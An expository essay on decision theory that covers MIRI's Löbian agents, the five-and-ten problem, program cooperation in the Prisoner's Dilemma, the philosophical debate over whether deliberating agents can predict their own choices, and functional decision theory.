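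2. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds the proof and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took $5 and got $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent did not take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this much from the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove P.
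6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and the agent never believes anything false. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and this is true only because it takes the $5. More thinking does not help, because a longer search lets the agent find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious".

They admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it does not, which biases it towards the wrong note. If the agent instead accepts any proof about the two payoffs and takes the note it shows to be better, its choice depends on which proof it finds first.

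The method of Soares and Fallenstein avoids the trap by starting its search with the best outcome, $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 leads to $10, it would take the $5 and get $5, which contradicts the proof, so no such proof exists if the axioms are sound. It finds a proof that taking the $10 leads to $10, and takes the $10. Soares and Fallenstein credited the general result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had shown in a 2014 MIRI report that an agent using the method on itself gets the best outcome it can prove it will get.

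But the method still fails when it evaluates a different program. Suppose that a program can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and that its code always returns Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program does not choose Medium. "If it chooses Medium, the outcome is 3" is then provable, because anything follows from a falsehood. If the method checks Medium before High, it gives Medium as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a sign that logical implication might be the wrong way to define a counterfactual. They were not sure that the question of what would happen if such a program chose High had an answer, and they asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

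People reliably take the $10. The example is a problem for one way of defining a good choice, and gives no reason to expect a machine built on other principles to take the $5. The problem is worth solving if designers of powerful AI systems need such a definition. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that designers needed MIRI's theoretical work in general.

### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

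LaVictoire's talk, "Decision theory and the logic of provability", covered work in which Löb's theorem is useful. He and five co-authors wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), about programs that play a single round of the game after reading each other's code. They wanted a program that could cooperate with programs different from itself without being exploitable.

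Several game theorists had already found a simple solution, which is to cooperate if and only if the opponent's code is identical to one's own. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against a program that differs from it by a single irrelevant character. Another obvious idea is to simulate the opponent. Two programs that do this never finish when they play each other, because each simulates the other simulating it, and so on.

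Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. It will therefore never cooperate with an opponent that defects, unless Peano arithmetic proves something false.

Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that neither could find a proof and both would defect.

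1. By the second program's code, if A is provable then B is true.
2. By the first program's code, if B is provable then A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable, so both are true.
4. The axioms can therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate.

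Slepnev had proved this first, in an unpublished draft. The two programs can use different programming languages and even different axioms, provided that the axioms have enough in common. The argument also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough.

Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was too generous, because it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. They designed PrudentBot to get the extra point from such an opponent. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because no proof exists that the defector will cooperate. Peano arithmetic cannot establish that no such proof exists without assuming its own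 consistency, since inconsistent axioms prove everything. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

FairBot's method resembles the five-and-ten agent's mistake, because in both cases a proof about what a program will do leads the program to do it. Both programs are therefore very simple examples of the self-predicting agents that the conference was about.

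The result does not settle the argument between CDT and its rivals. Barasz and colleagues drew an analogy with Newcomb's problem and said that alternatives to CDT and EDT had inspired the work. But someone submitting a program to play against FairBot gets 2 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting a constant defector. The submission causes this difference because the opponent reads it, so a follower of CDT would submit FairBot too. FairBot itself follows a rule without comparing its options. The proofs show that good rules exist, and a causal decision theorist can accept this while insisting that a rational player who had to choose afresh after the exchange of code would defect.

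### Slepnev, Fallenstein and Armstrong

Slepnev gave the last talk of the conference, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*. According to his slides, he wanted to know what the correct decision is when reasoning uses no resources, and was not trying to model human decisions or build efficient AI.

He started with the example of an agent that is offered chocolate. In his model, the agent is a sentence A of arithmetic, which is true if the agent says yes, and the world is a sentence U, which is true if the agent gets chocolate. The agent says yes if it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no. If the world rewards "yes", the proof is easy and the agent gets chocolate. If the world rewards "no", the agent finds no such proof, as long as arithmetic is consistent, so it says no and also gets chocolate.

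For Newcomb's problem he used a perfect predictor and wrote down these equations, where A now means that the agent takes one box:

The predictor foresees one box ↔ A

The agent gets the $1,000 ↔ not A

The agent gets the $1,000,000 ↔ the predictor foresees one box

The agent looks for a proof that some choice gets it both sums, then for a proof that some choice gets it the million alone, and so on through the worse outcomes. It cannot prove that either choice gets both sums, but it can prove that taking one box gets the million, so it takes one box.

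A two-boxer would object to the first equation. The equation is true, but the agent uses it to reason from a different choice to a different prediction, and under CDT an agent should hold the prediction fixed. The model shows how to carry out a one-boxer's reasoning in arithmetic, but it gives a two-boxer no new reason to accept that reasoning.

Slepnev also discussed an absent-minded driver who, to get home, has to drive straight on at the first of two identical junctions and turn off at the second, but cannot remember which one he has reached. If he always does the same thing, he never gets home. If he tosses a coin at each junction, driving on for heads and turning off for tails, he gets home a quarter of the time, when the first toss is heads and the second is tails. The coin helps him only by letting him act differently at two places that look the same, whereas in "Dicing with Death"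 it helped because Death could not predict it.

He ended with open questions, such as what happens when several agents prove things about each other and then bargain. In 2011 he had used a game, which Soares and Fallenstein cite, to show why this could be awkward. A human and a machine each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the machine can simulate her perfectly can write 9. The machine's best reply is then 1, so it gets the smaller share even though it is the better predictor.

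Fallenstein's title, "Vingean Reflection", refers to the problem of trusting a mind whose exact decisions one cannot predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares applied the idea to an AI system that improves itself and has to judge whether its more intelligent later versions will reason reliably.

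Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an agent that builds a successor. Suppose the agent will build the successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe. The agent cannot check each action in advance, so it needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, this principle becomes "whatever my own axioms prove is true". By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this about every statement could prove every statement, including "0 = 1". A consistent agent therefore cannot have this kind of trust in a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, or in a more powerful one.

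Armstrong spoke about anthropic decision theory, his proposal for agents who do not know which of several identical copies they are, or which of several identical moments they are in. The usual example is Sleeping Beauty, who is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and forgets each waking. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be in tails when she wakes, but Armstrong asked what she should do. At each waking, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to 67 cents, because tails lets her win twice. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay up to 50 cents. Two people with different goals can therefore bet differently even if they agree about the coin.

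### The philosophers' talks and the discussions

No participant's account of the discussions has turned up. The closest is a comment by Slepnev under *[LINK] Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals*, a post about a talk he later gave in Tel Aviv. He said the talk was pretty much the one he had given in Cambridge.

MIRI's researchers were reading their hosts' work. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* cites five works by Ahmed, including "Dicing with Death", and two by Price. Soares and Fallenstein agreed with Ahmed that a predictor does not have to be perfect to cause trouble for CDT, but they counted Price's work of 1986 and 1991 among the attempts to repair EDT, which they judged largely unsuccessful. There is no sign that Price had been reading MIRI's work.

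The programme gives only titles for the philosophers' talks. Four concerned choices made over time: Haas on pre-commitment, Rabinowicz on planning and self-prediction, Steele on dynamic coherence, and Stefánsson on risk aversion and dynamic consistency. An agent that makes a plan has to consider whether it will still want to carry it out later. The CDT agent that would commit itself to cooperation before it is copied, but not afterwards, has the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein knew some of the philosophical work on this, and named the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies, as a forerunner of UDT.

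Easwaran and Greene spoke about Newcomb's problem and related problems. Stern spoke about interventionist decision theory, which works out an act's effects by cutting the act off from its own causes in a causal graph. Soares, who spoke next, had used the same technique to state causal decision theory before criticising it. Campbell-Moore spoke after LaVictoire, about rational requirements and self-reference.

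The talks closest to the announced theme were about whether agents can predict their own choices. Price spoke on "What Ramsey got right". He took from Ramsey the idea that a person who is deciding cannot treat the decision as just another event to predict. Ismael spoke on "Choice and the paradox of predictability". On Monday afternoon Joyce gave "The epistemology of choice", and Hájek followed with "Deliberation welcomes prediction", a title that contradicted Price's view.

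## Can an agent predict its own choice while deliberating?

Suppose you are deciding whether to order red or white wine with dinner. A friend who knows your habits might be 70% confident that you will order red. Price and several other philosophers think that you cannot rationally have any degree of confidence about which you will order until you have decided. An option-credence is an agent's degree of belief that it will perform an act it is now deciding about, and the crowding-out thesis is the claim that a deliberating agent cannot rationally have option-credences. The name comes from Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, who used the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The thesis does not apply to other people's choices, or to your own choices at other times. You can rationally be 70% confident that you will order red next Tuesday, as long as you are not yet deciding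 what to order then.

The wine example comes from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), which has the same title as his Cambridge talk. In the paper, he thanks Price and eight audiences, including the one at the 2015 conference.

The thesis matters to decision theory because Joyce's version of CDT uses option-credences. In his gun example, the agent settles when its probability of having the lesion reaches 0.25. About 67% of people who shoot have the lesion, and about 5% of people who do not shoot. The agent therefore reaches 0.25 when it is 32% confident that it will shoot:

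0.32 × 0.67 + 0.68 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25

If the crowding-out thesis is true, an agent that is still deliberating cannot have that 32%, and Joyce needs a different answer to Egan.

### Bets on one's own act

Philosophers often measure credences by bets. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Hájek quotes a 1977 passage in which Wolfgang Spohn argues that this measure makes no sense for an agent's own acts.

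To see why, suppose that red wine is worth $10 to you and white is worth $8. While you are choosing, the waiter offers you a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if you order red. You now have four options:

| | Buy the ticket | Refuse the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Order red | $10 + $1 − $0.70 = $10.30 | $10 |
| Order white | $8 − $0.70 = $7.30 | $8 |

You order red and buy the ticket. You would do the same if the ticket cost 99 cents, so by the betting measure you are certain that you will order red. The measure would give the same result even if white were worth $9.99 to you and you had been dithering for ten minutes.

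The results are stranger if the ticket pays when you order white. You prefer red by $2, so you will buy the ticket and order white only if the ticket pays at least $2 more than it costs. You would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1, up to $3 for one that pays $5, and up to $98 for one that pays $100. By the betting measure, your credence that you will order white is then 0, 0.6 and 0.98, respectively. These figures depend on how much you prefer red and on the size of the prize, not on how likely you are to order white.

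Spohn also argued that option-credences have no use. When you choose, you need to know what each act would lead to and how much you would like the results, but not how likely you are to perform the act.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, went further and gave up option-credences. If the betting price is your credence, you are certain that you will order red as soon as you prefer it. But Levi held that an act is one of your options only if you regard it as a serious possibility that you will perform it. Once you are certain that you will order red, white is no longer an option, and you have nothing to choose between. Principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out some options, but they would then never have any to rule out.

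Levi was replying to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who later spoke at the 2015 conference. Rabinowicz had objected that someone willing to order red and buy the ticket may not be willing to buy the ticket on its own. Levi answered that there is no such thing as buying it on its own while the order is up to you. He thought an agent could consistently have option-credences if it never used them to calculate expected values, but that they would then be a "useless epiphenomenon".

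Levi also thought that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, is not a proper decision problem. The problem gives the predictor's record, for example that 95% of the people it expected to take one box did so. EDT instead needs the probability of each prediction given the agent's choice. To calculate this from the record, the agent has to start with a probability for each prediction, and those probabilities and the record together give it option-credences. If the predictor is right 95% of the time and the agent thinks the two predictions equally likely, the agent's probability of taking one box is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

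This objection is easy to avoid by stating in the story that the prediction will be right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses. EDT's formula then uses no credences about what the agent will choose. Levi himself accepted theories that start from conditional probabilities of this kind.

### Hájek's case for option-credences

Hájek rejected the betting measure. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does so every night. If someone offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. The offer would change the credence it is supposed to measure, but that doesn't mean he had no credence before the offer. Rabinowicz and Joyce had already made similar replies. The reply seems right, because the wine tickets show only that bets are a bad way to measure option-credences, and you could still have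 them.

Levi's other argument depends on the agent being certain that it will choose rationally. Hájek replied that few people should be so sure of themselves. Even someone who is sure may not yet know which option is rational, and deliberates to find out. If an ideally rational agent sees the best option at once, it does not deliberate. Hájek also pointed out that you can be certain you will order red wine and still be able to order white.

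Price had argued differently. In 2007 he held that, from the agent's own point of view, there is no evidence about what the agent will choose. In 2012 he added that a deliberating agent has a special authority over its own acts, which overrides any prediction. Hájek thought this was backwards. You and your friend both know how you have chosen in the past, but you can also feel a slight leaning towards the red that nobody else can detect. If your authority overrides other evidence, then your friend, not you, should lack a credence.

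He also listed the problems with doing without option-credences. Suppose that in the afternoon your credence in ordering red is 0.5. According to the thesis, you lose that credence when you open the menu, and you have one again, now 1, when you have decided. But conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule, allows you to change a credence only when you learn something, and you learned nothing by opening the menu.

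The gaps also spread to credences about things other than your own choice. If you are choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and know that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, you cannot have a credence about whether she will worry. If you have a twin who always chooses as you do, you cannot have a credence about what he will choose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, neither copy could have an opinion about how likely the other is to confess, though each could still be sure that the other will choose as it does.

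Hájek's simplest example is also the hardest to answer. While choosing, you can judge that you are more likely to drink red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to drink either than a shot of petrol. If you can make these comparisons, you seem to have at least rough option-credences.

According to a footnote by Hájek, Price suggested in his talk at the 2015 conference that a deliberating agent may have option-credences after all, but that they are "muted" and do not guide the decision in the usual way. Hájek took this as a retreat from the crowding-out thesis, since a muted credence is still a credence. He also asked what a credence is if it does none of the things that credences normally do. Price had already changed his position before the talk, so the footnote is not evidence that the discussions in Cambridge changed it.

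### Choices that are hard to carry out

Katia Vavova, a philosopher at Mount Holyoke College, replied in the same volume with *Deliberation and prediction*. She agreed that Hájek had undermined much of the support for the thesis, but thought that his examples were too easy, because anyone who decides to order red wine can do it. She took a harder example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. You are thinking about running a marathon, which requires months of training, and in the past you have kept about 30% of your exercise resolutions. Believing that you will keep this one goes against the evidence, but if you believe that you will probably give up, it is hard to see how you can sincerely resolve to run.

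Suppose instead that you would certainly do the training, but the race allocates places by lottery and you have a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on your running in both cases. Vavova thought that you should not treat the cases alike, because you can decide to keep training but not to win a lottery. Someone who treats her own laziness as a matter of luck may give up as a result.

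Vavova thought your record still matters, since a smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit will plan badly, perhaps by trying it alone in a stressful month. She therefore proposed a weaker thesis, that deliberation complicates prediction. You have a credence about whether you will succeed, but it plays a different part in your thinking than in the bookmaker's. She sketched two ways to make this precise. The runner might be more confident of success than the 30% chance warrants, or less sure that 30% is the right estimate.

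It is not clear that either sketch works. The runner's past resolutions were also up to her, and she broke 70% of them, so the fact that this one is up to her seems to give her no reason to expect better. Both sketches also allow her to have a credence about her own success while she is deciding, so Vavova is closer to Hájek than to Price on the crowding-out thesis itself.

### Gaps and transparency

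Price wrote his answer to Hájek with Yang Liu, and they presented it on 17 March at a workshop on AI, decision theory and severe uncertainty at Trinity College, Cambridge. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which helped pay for the workshop, Ahmed spoke on future discounting, Richard Bradley of the London School of Economics on "Deciding with Confidence", and Campbell-Moore on risk avoidance. Bernhard Salow of Cambridge also spoke, but nobody from MIRI was on the programme.

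The workshop took place in 2016 or 2017. It cannot have been before Liu came to Cambridge in autumn 2015, and it is not on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's dated list of workshops from May 2017 to July 2018. Price also gave the talk at Columbia in October 2016. In the abstract of *Heart of DARCness*, Price (2016) wrote that the two sides often talked past each other. The title plays on Hájek's name for the crowding-out thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or DARC.

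The published version, *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019), first argues that gaps in an agent's credences are harmless. In one example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, finds new evidence at lunch, and then paces the garden working out what it means. While she is pacing, saying that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. An airport arrivals board has a similar gap while its flaps are turning. Liu and Price treat deliberation as a way of updating beliefs about what one will do. If so, Hájek's complaint about vanishing credences applies to every thinker who needs time to think, and the problem lies in a mathematical model that assumes instant updating.

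One could reply that Marple still has the 75% figure in her head and will replace it when she is ready. Liu and Price agreed that she might, and thought that whether to call the figure a credence was a question about words. They also admitted that faster thinking would shrink the gap. The comparison with Marple therefore answers Hájek's complaint but gives no special reason why agents cannot predict their own choices.

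They turned to Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) for that. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window, whereas you would search your memory if they asked whether you believed yesterday that it would rain. You answer the question about your present belief by answering a question about the weather, and philosophers call this the transparency of belief. Moran thought that action works the same way. If someone asks what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering what you have most reason to do and deciding.

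Liu and Price illustrated this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. If the owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow, she has asked two different questions. If her second question is instead whether he expects to order it today, she has asked for his order twice. He can find out what he will order only by making up his mind, and while he does so he cannot also infer it from evidence about himself, such as how often he has had toast this week. Liu and Price took this to be the true part of the crowding-out thesis. They also used it to answer Hájek's point that agents have better evidence than onlookers. Only the guest can learn what he will order by deciding, but while he decides he gives up the ability to predict it from evidence as an onlooker would.

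They accepted that the thesis is false on some readings. For example, a phone could predict the guest's order from his history while he hesitates. They did not count the phone as part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for the order, but someone who counts the guest and his phone as a single agent has a counterexample. They also allowed the guest to have a credence about his order that comes from a tentative decision. They excluded only credences about his current choice that are based on evidence about himself.

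Transparency is a good description of how people usually decide, but it is less clear that the guest would be irrational to consider how often he has had toast this week. Vavova's runner and smoker have good reasons to look at their records, though their training and struggles lie in the future. Ramsey noted that people can wonder whether they will be able to keep something up, but only by thinking of their future selves as separate. On this view, the runner's 30% is a prediction about what someone else will do on future mornings, so the crowding-out thesis does not apply to it. This protects the thesis from Vavova's examples, but it also means that the thesis rules out much less.

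### Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price tried to show that Joyce already agreed with them. The claim was surprising because Joyce had written in 2002 that deliberation does not crowd out prediction but "mandates it".

Joyce reasoned that an agent that regards an act as under its control is certain that it will perform the act if it decides to. While it deliberates, it also has some confidence that it will decide to, and this confidence grows as the act comes to look better than the alternatives. The certainty and the confidence together give the agent an option-credence.

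The agent's confidence seems to grow without any evidence, which would normally be wishful thinking. Joyce answered with the philosopher David Velleman's idea that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Suppose you are sure that you will stay if you believe you will stay, and leave if you believe you will leave. You can then believe either, whatever your other evidence, because your belief will be true. In 2007 Joyce added what he called the evidential autonomy thesis: a deliberating rational agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do.

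According to Liu and Price, this is the crowding-out thesis in different words. Ramsey treated intentions and beliefs as separate, so for him an agent first forms an intention and only then believes that it will act. Joyce counted an intention as partly a belief, which means the two grow together. When Levi denied that a deliberating agent can predict its act, he meant prediction from ordinary evidence, which Joyce's agent does not need. Joyce had called the probabilities of acts "a kind of epiphenomena" five years before Levi used nearly the same phrase against them. Joyce also agreed that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

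The dispute over whether a growing intention counts as a credence is mostly verbal, but two differences remain. The first is that Joyce allows a deliberating agent to ignore the evidence about itself, whereas Liu and Price think an agent cannot deliberate without setting that evidence aside. They said themselves that Joyce's wording was a little too weak. Consider a smoker who is deciding whether to light a cigarette now and who has given in at this hour every day for a month. Joyce would let her take that record into account while she decides, but Liu and Price would say that she has then stopped deliberating.

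The other difference appears in the gun example, where the agent's growing confidence that it will shoot gives it a reason not to. Its option-credence therefore affects what it should do, even though the credence does not appear directly in the formula for the value of shooting. In a footnote, Liu and Price divided this kind of deliberation into steps, with the agent revising a partial intention at each one. On their account, the agent may have a credence about its act between steps, and the crowding-out thesis applies only within a step. This seems consistent, but an agent that predicts itself between steps is predicting itself while it deliberates, in the ordinary sense of "deliberates", so Hájek could accept the thesis in this limited form.

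Price had moved further than the others. In 2012 he held that an agent's authority over its acts rules out predicting them. By 2019 he and Liu accepted that whether this is true depends on the meanings of "credence", "agent" and "deliberation", though they still presented their papers as a defence of the thesis. Hájek's paper defends the view he had announced in the title of his 2015 talk. Liu and Price claim that Joyce was on their side all along, but Joyce, who commented on a draft, does not seem to have published a reply. Neither does Levi, whom they also thank for comments.

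### Programs that predict themselves

MIRI's work on programs that prove facts about their own output raises a similar problem. Hájek, Vavova, and Liu and Price do not mention this work, although LaVictoire had spoken on the same day of the 2015 conference as Joyce and Hájek. Soares and Fallenstein had pointed out that EDT's formula gives 0/0 for any act that the agent is certain it will not perform. Levi would say that such an act is not an option, so a program that has proved it will go left has no choice to make. This does not help a designer who needs the program to compare left with right before it moves.

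Hájek thinks an agent can have a conditional probability given an act without having a probability for the act itself, which would avoid dividing zero by zero. A program could then have a probability for what would happen if it went right, even if it were certain to go left. But the designer would still have to decide what that probability should be, which is the problem logical counterfactuals were meant to solve.

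The five-and-ten agent breaks a rule that Joyce and Price both accept, because its reason for taking the $5 over the $10 is a proof that depends on its taking the $5. A person offered the two notes compares them without thinking about which one he is likely to take. A program that searches for proofs about its own code has no such habit unless somebody builds it in. Liu and Price attribute the habit to the responsibility agents take for their choices, but a programmer could not work out from that explanation how to reproduce it.

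In a July 2019 blog post, *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell made a more direct comparison with computing. She imagined a machine that predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy, and a rebel called Bob. When Bob sees the probability the machine gives to one of his acts, he performs the act only if that probability is below 50%. The machine can therefore predict Bob only if he doesn't see its prediction. If Bob is his own prediction machine, he cannot both predict himself accurately and rebel. Askell compared this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which no program can solve for every program and input.

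Askell concluded that deliberation may limit prediction, in the sense that nobody can always predict a free agent who sees the prediction. Unlike the crowding-out thesis, this limit applies to onlookers as well as the agent, but it allows most predictions to succeed. She also used Bob as a counterexample to Joyce's remark that it is always fallacious to choose an act because one is likely, or unlikely, to perform it. Bob enjoys defying predictions, so being likely to do something gives him a reason not to do it.

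A programmer could build Bob's contrariness into a program. Suppose the program first looks for a proof that it will not take the $10, and takes the $10 at once if it finds one. If its axioms prove only truths, it will never find such a proof, because it would then take the $10 and make the proved statement false. The program therefore never becomes certain in this way that it will leave the $10, so taking it remains a serious possibility, as Levi thought every option should be.

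## Functional decision theory and its reception by philosophers, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI addressed two papers to academic philosophers defending functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. According to MIRI's *New paper*, FDT generalises UDT, makes fewer philosophical commitments and is easier to explain.

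Soares and Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist affiliated with Rutgers University and the University of Illinois, introduced FDT through short examples in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017). They circulated the paper in March and presented it at a philosophy workshop in Seattle in May, so the Cambridge workshop of July 2017 cannot have influenced this version. Yudkowsky and Soares followed in October with a longer defence, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

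### The decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares began by comparing Newcomb's problem with a version of the smoking problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. An agent who will face both problems does best on average by taking one box and then smoking. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, neither CDT nor EDT, with or without the tickle defence, recommends both.

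Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody could consistently take one box and smoke, because in each problem something the agent cannot influence has settled whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares replied with an example from Yudkowsky's earlier work. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts before either problem begins, one to take a single box and one not to smoke. She signs the first because it will change what the predictor foresees, but refuses the second because it will not change whether she has the lesion. So the two problems differ even by her own standards.

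Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the predictor differs from the lesion in having an accurate model of the agent. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both will show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. The agent's choice and a good prediction of it are related in this way. An FDT agent therefore does not consider the possibility that she takes both boxes while an accurate model of her takes one. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the connection is weaker but still there.

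Soares and Levinstein stated the rule using causal graphs, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In these graphs, arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. The expression do(X = x) means that one sets X to x, updates everything downstream of X, and leaves the rest alone. CDT and FDT then differ only in what the agent imagines setting:

CDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | do(Act = A)) × U(A & Sᵢ)

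FDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | do(FDT(P, G) = A)) × U(A & Sᵢ)

FDT(P, G) is the output of an agent's decision function, given her probabilities P and her graph G. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) imagines changing her act while a prediction of it stays the same, because the act does not cause the prediction. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function, and both her act and the prediction change with it.

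For this to work, the graph needs an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein had found in 2015 that nobody had a general rule for drawing such arrows, and that was still true in 2017. Soares and Levinstein said a full version of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of when two algorithms are similar. They left both for later because they thought it was clear where the arrows should go in their examples.

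### Two appointments with Death

Their main example is a version of Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper that works like Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" without the coin. In their version, Death is a perfect predictor, your life is worth $1,000 to you, and you can stay in Damascus for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

Let s be your confidence that you will stay. Because Death predicts perfectly, s is also your confidence that he will be in Damascus. By CDT's formula:

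Stay: (1 − s) × 1,000

Flee: s × 1,000 − 1

If you start out 90% confident that you will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. On Joyce's account of deliberation, you then keep revising s until it reaches 0.5005, where the two options are equally good. Soares and Levinstein assumed that a CDT agent then tosses a mental coin with those odds. Death can predict the toss too, so the agent always dies, and almost half the time it also pays the dollar to flee.

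An EDT agent assumes that Death will be wherever she goes, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1. An FDT agent gets the same figures by considering what happens under each output of her decision function. If the output is "flee", both she and Death go to Aleppo, and she loses a dollar as well as her life.

| | Stay | Flee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, after deliberation | $499.50 | $499.50 | Either |
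| EDT | $0 | −$1 | Stay |
| FDT | $0 | −$1 | Stay |

Soares and Levinstein also used Ahmed's case with the coin against CDT. They accepted that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they devised a case that they thought no standard version could escape. In Death on Olympus, the trip to Aleppo is free, and you can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. The payoffs in dollars are:

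| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing pays less than going to either city, wherever Death is, so a CDT agent never climbs. It dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb, die and get $500.

Soares and Levinstein thought cases like this had clearer answers than Newcomb's problem, on which they admitted intuitions were divided. But Olympus has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The climber takes an option that is worse wherever Death is, just as a one-boxer takes an option that is worse whatever is in the box. A two-boxer who isn't persuaded by the one-boxers' million has no obvious reason to be persuaded by the climber's $500.

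Other philosophers have tried to reconcile the two older theories, EDT and CDT. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends Simon Huttegger's account of deliberation, on which the two theories end up recommending the same acts.

### Termites, lesions and psychopaths

FDT and EDT disagree about a blackmail letter to a homeowner whose house may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest predictor asks for $1,000, and she writes only if the owner has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. The letter to the share-trading system in the 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein follows the same rule.

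As before, an EDT agent who gets the letter pays. An FDT agent reasons that the termites do not depend on her decision function. The revised draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a philosophy journal later accepted sets out the calculation, where t is the probability of termites:

Pay: −1,001,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

Refuse: −1,000,000t

On these figures, refusing is better by $1,000 whatever t is. The first line slightly overstates the cost of paying, because an owner who has termites and would pay never gets the letter, so she never pays the $1,000. Correcting for this reduces the difference to $1,000(1 − t), but refusing is still better unless she is certain she has termites.

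Soares and Levinstein also discussed Joyce's gun example, where the agent settles when it is 25% confident that it has the lesion that makes people shoot and miss. They calculated that if shooting and having the lesion were almost perfectly correlated, a CDT agent would still shoot a quarter of the time and nearly always miss, for an average payoff of −7.5, whereas people who never shoot get 0. They thought it irrational to do predictably worse.

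It is less clear what an FDT agent should do. FDT is a fixed mathematical function, so a lesion cannot change its output. It has to affect what people do by some other route. In one version of the story, everyone has built-in wiring that overrides FDT with probability y and shoots or abstains automatically. FDT is in control the rest of the time, so the expected gain from advising people to shoot is:

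(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

FDT therefore recommends shooting, the same answer that Egan had used as an objection to CDT. Soares and Levinstein granted that people who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, but attributed this to factors that following FDT cannot change. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem explain their smaller winnings in much the same way. FDT's defenders distinguish the two cases on the grounds that the contents of the box depend on the agent's decision function, while the lesion does not.

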